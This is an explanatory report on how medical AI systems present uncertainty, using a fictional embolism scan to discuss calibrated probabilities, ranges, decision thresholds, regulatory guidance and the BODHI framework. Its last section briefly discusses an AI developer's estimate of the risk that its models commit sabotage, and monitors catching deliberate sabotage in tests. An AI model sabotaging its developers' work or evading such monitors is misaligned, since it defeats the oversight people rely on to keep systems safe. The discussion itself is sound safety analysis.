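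The report has to state what each percentage measures. A reader might take "Pulmonary embolism: 70%" to mean that an artery is 70% blocked. Hart and colleagues recommend writing "70% certain" for experts' judgements, so that readers don't mistake them for frequencies. But an AI system's recalibrated number is based on a frequency, so "a 70% chance that this scan shows an embolism" is probably clearer, though this is a matter of judgement.

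There is little reason to add a standard phrase to a numerical range. Mandel and Irwin found no significant benefit from putting a word beside a range, and "likely" has three official meanings, which could create new confusion. If an institution insists on a phrase, the number should come first. Hart and colleagues cite evidence that English readers interpret the number and phrase more consistently in that order.

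For the general public, the EFSA manual recommends stating the more likely outcome, so a 5% risk becomes "95% certain" that the event won't happen. That advice is risky for a severe condition, because a 5% chance of an embolism may justify another test. The IPCC's guidance for its authors suggests giving the chances of both outcomes, since people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

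### The reference group and the digits

The hospital has records of 400 earlier scans that the system rated about as highly as this one. A panel of radiologists who hadn't seen the ratings confirmed an embolism in 332 of them (83%). But this patient moved during the scan, which blurred part of the image. The panel confirmed an embolism in 42 of the 60 earlier scans with similar blur (70%) and in 290 of the 340 sharp ones (85%).

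The blurred scans resemble this patient's more closely, but there are fewer of them. The 83% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points and the 70% to within about 12, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The gap between blurred and sharp scans is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the report should print 70%. But the developer should have decided to separate blurred scans before looking at the outcomes, because someone who tried twenty irrelevant groupings would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a gap this large in at least one.

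Experimental support for showing accuracy on similar cases is thin, because the small gain in the income-prediction experiment could have been luck.

Hart and colleagues advise using only as many significant figures as the assessment justifies, usually one or two, even though software can easily print the probability as 70.34%. Sixty cases don't fully justify even the second digit, because estimating a rate of 70% to within half a point would take more than 32,000 cases. But heavy rounding also reduces accuracy. Sampling error in the 70% already adds about 0.0035 to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5 points typically adds only another 0.0002, while rounding to the nearest 10 adds 0.0008, almost a quarter as much as the sampling error. It is therefore reasonable to report "70%" with a range. For rare outcomes, the developer should count significant figures instead of decimal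 places, because rounding 0.4% to a whole percentage would report a real risk as zero.

The report should print the 70% estimate alongside the range of 58% to 82% for the blurred scans, because readers tend to focus on one end of a range, as Hart and colleagues warn. Many people also dislike ambiguity and prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance somewhere between 20% and 40%. If the doctor has to choose now between treating and waiting, the central estimate is enough. Expected losses change in a straight line with the probability, so the possibility that it is higher offsets the possibility that it is lower. The range becomes useful when she could get more evidence before choosing.

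### Evidence quality on its own line

In a 1976 trial, analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a separate letter for their confidence in the sources. The agency ended the trial, according to the National Intelligence University, although some of its later reports still gave odds as numbers.

Probability and evidence quality are separate, but they constrain each other. The university illustrates this with two imaginary forecasts. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. For the same reason, an embolism report can combine "70%" with "limited evidence", but a doctor should be suspicious of "99%" with "limited evidence".

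The evidence line is most useful if it describes the specific weakness. A doctor can learn from "Movement blurred the lower right lung" what another scan could fix, but not from "moderate confidence". If enough past patients had repeat scans, the developer can also estimate how much a new one would change the probability. In this case, a sharp repeat scan has a 70% chance of raising it to 96% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 9%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, has to equal the current probability of 70%, and it does, since 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 9 is about 70. If the average were 80%, the report should already give 80%.

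### The thresholds and the finished report

The hospital considers a delay in treating a real embolism four times as harmful as unneeded treatment. By the rule derived earlier, treatment should start when the probability of an embolism is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The hospital also considers the harm of a wrong finding twenty times the burden of a radiologist's review, so a positive finding can go without review only when the probability is above 95%. At 70%, the doctor should start treatment and have a radiologist check the scan. The words "high confidence" might have led her to skip the check.

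Another patient with the same 70% probability might need different advice. If he has just had a brain haemorrhage, unneeded blood thinners could be three times as harmful as a delay, which would raise the treatment threshold to 75%. The doctor should then wait for the radiologist. Because 75% lies inside the 58–82% range, better evidence could easily change that decision. Printing the threshold beside the advice lets the doctor see when the advice doesn't fit her patient.

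| Part of the report | Text, with fictional figures | Support for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | There is a 70% chance that this scan shows a pulmonary embolism. | Reading experiments favour numbers over phrases |
| Next step | Ask a radiologist to review the scan now (required below 95%). Start treatment while waiting (threshold 20%), unless the patient has a high risk of bleeding. | Decision theory supports using thresholds; printing them is a judgement |
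| Past cases | Radiologists confirmed an embolism in 42 of 60 similar scans at this hospital. The true rate could be between 58% and 82%. | One experiment, with a small and uncertain benefit |
| Evidence quality | Limited. Movement blurred the lower right lung. | Judgement |
| What would change the figure | A sharp repeat scan has a 70% chance of raising it to 96% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 9%. | Judgement |

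The finding and the next step come first because a doctor in an emergency department may read nothing else. EFSA similarly puts a simple message at the top of its public communications and the details below. Nobody has shown that doctors make better decisions with this combination of lines, so a hospital should test the whole report before adopting it.

### What official guidance requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) would rule out the original embolism sentence because it bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to use its standard likelihood terms, so a percentage alone wouldn't comply. Its requirement that analysts explain how a major judgement differs from the previous one would suit medical AI well. A doctor who sees 70% today would want to know that the estimate was 40% yesterday and why it changed.

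Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences didn't end the confusion between them. In 2019, the National Intelligence University found that agencies were still revising their advice on confidence levels and said that most reports appeared to default to "moderate". One option it suggested was to replace confidence levels altogether.

The climate panel also uses two scales. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between its sources as low, medium or high. These ratings help them choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which readers shouldn't interpret as probabilities. A separate likelihood scale does express probabilities, but its categories overlap, so an outcome with a 99.5% probability is "likely",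 "very likely" and "virtually certain". When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues prefer a probability range or a full distribution to these terms.

The panel's authors should generally assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. This rule protects readers from poorly supported numbers, but it would leave the embolism patient's doctor without a number when the scan was blurred. She has to decide tonight whether to treat or wait, so an estimate of 70% with its weaknesses stated is more useful to her than no number.

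EFSA's manual, by Hart and colleagues, comes closest to requiring numbers. When assessors have expressed their uncertainty as a probability, communicators must pass on the number and not replace it with words. Assessors who can't give a probability should say so. Exceptions arise where laws require an unqualified verdict such as "safe" or "not safe". The probabilities are experts' subjective judgements and may never be checked against outcomes. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that part of their advice rests on reasoning instead of experiments, and that they found little research on communicating subjective probabilities.

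In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorisation for AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that they describe a device's outputs and how clinicians will use them, evaluate performance across patient groups, and explain any alert thresholds that users can change. The guidance is non-binding, so it can't require manufacturers to report a probability for each case. The FDA's agenda for device guidance lists the final version on its "B-list".

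The FDA relaxed a separate policy on clinical decision-support software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency will use its discretion not to enforce device requirements against some tools that give a single recommendation. This applies when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the policy's other criteria. Doctors using such a tool may see no alternatives, so a probability would especially help them judge how firm the recommendation is. The policy doesn't cover the embolism system, because US law keeps software that analyses medical images under the device rules.

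The EU AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Once those rules apply, developers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and help users interpret the output. A developer could meet the accuracy requirement with a figure for the whole system, such as the share of embolisms it detects. In the income-prediction experiment, showing people an overall figure like this did little to help them decide when to follow the AI.

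None of these documents requires anyone to report a calibrated probability for each case. A hospital that wants these probabilities has to ask for them and the validation data when buying a system.

### Scores and alerts in medical products

The FDA's draft mentions overlays, heat maps, quality indicators and alerts as ways for medical AI products to display their results. An alert is in effect a confidence label with two categories, because it shows only whether an internal score has passed a threshold.

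A numerical score isn't necessarily a probability. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Each score covers roughly a tenth of examinations, ranked by how suspicious they look, so a 10 means the examination is in the most suspicious tenth. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer and 5 of those 6 were in the top tenth, a score of 10 would mean a 5% chance of cancer. A woman who saw "10/10" without an explanation might think she almost certainly had it.

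Scores from 0 to 100, such as the "abnormality score" in Lunit's chest X-ray software, are even easier to mistake for percentages. Developers often train classifiers on data with far more disease than a clinic sees, which inflates the scores just as a fall in a clinic's disease rate does. If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance of disease in a group where half the patients had it, the same score would mean only about a 17% chance in a clinic where 5% have it. A colour based on the score would be misleading for the same reason, and the error would be harder to notice.

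*FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions*, an interpretation of the agency's guidance by the consultancy Emergo by UL, suggests that manufacturers display confidence levels and require users to check the AI's work when confidence falls below a threshold. As with abstention, the threshold is reliable only if the confidence levels are calibrated probabilities.

### BODHI and the choice of response

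Some designers would have the system adapt its response to its confidence instead of printing a number. Cajas Ordoñez, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overconfidence*, argue that AI systems built to do well on benchmarks often give fluent answers that hide gaps in their knowledge. Their alternative, the *BODHI Framework* from the international research consortium MIT Critical Data, uses one of four kinds of response, depending on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case.

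| | Routine case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert and reframe the problem |

BODHI works through prompts, so a hospital could add it to an existing language model without retraining. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes two passes. In the first, the model classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information and danger signs, and drafts one or two questions. In the second, it writes the type of reply the matrix selects. According to MIT News, if the model detects that its confidence exceeds the evidence, it can request a specific test or recommend a specialist.

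*An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan et al., 2026) tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a difficult medical benchmark, with five runs for each of two small OpenAI models.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score without BODHI | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Overall score with BODHI | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Asked clarifying questions without BODHI | 7.8% | 0.0% |
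| Asked clarifying questions with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |

Communication scores fell by roughly 12 percentage points for both models. The researchers consider this an acceptable trade-off and suggest that the benchmark penalises hedges and questions that make an answer safer.

The reported effect sizes look very large. GPT-4.1-mini's overall score rose by 16.6 points, reported as 11.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation must be about 1.4 points. That is probably the variation between the averages of repeated runs, because scores on individual cases would vary much more. The effect size is therefore good evidence that BODHI changes the model's behaviour consistently, but we can learn little from it about how much a typical patient would gain.

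The results also do not show whether BODHI can distinguish uncertain cases from clear ones. Its questions may have been appropriate for such difficult cases, but a model that asks them 97% of the time does little to help a doctor identify the uncertain ones. The abstract reports no measure of calibration, and the first pass relies on the model to estimate its own uncertainty, which language models often do poorly. Critical Data calls the results preliminary, and the team still has to test the system with clinicians.

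Each BODHI category, like a BI-RADS category, comes with a next step for the user, which a bare "high confidence" lacks. BODHI's weakness is its treatment of harm. Critical Data describes the second dimension as "clinical stakes" in one place and "clinical complexity" in another, and the two can differ. A routine scan with a 5% chance of a fatal clot is simple to read but has high stakes. A hospital could keep the four responses and use calibrated probabilities and harm-based thresholds to choose among them.

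### Risk labels in AI developers' reports

AI developers use similar labels for the risks of their own models. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk that sabotage by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low" but not negligible. A number would be clearer, because "very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and for a catastrophe that difference could decide whether releasing the model is acceptable. Labels also can't be added up across several models or years. But nobody has a record of such catastrophes against which to calibrate the number, so a precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement. An upper limit, such as "below 1 in 1,000", would at least let outsiders compare the estimate with a threshold and question the reasoning behind it. Developers can also measure some of the things the argument depends on, such as how often a monitoring system catches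 deliberate sabotage in tests. If they can't defend even an upper limit, the report should follow EFSA's rule for its assessors and say that nobody can assess the probability.
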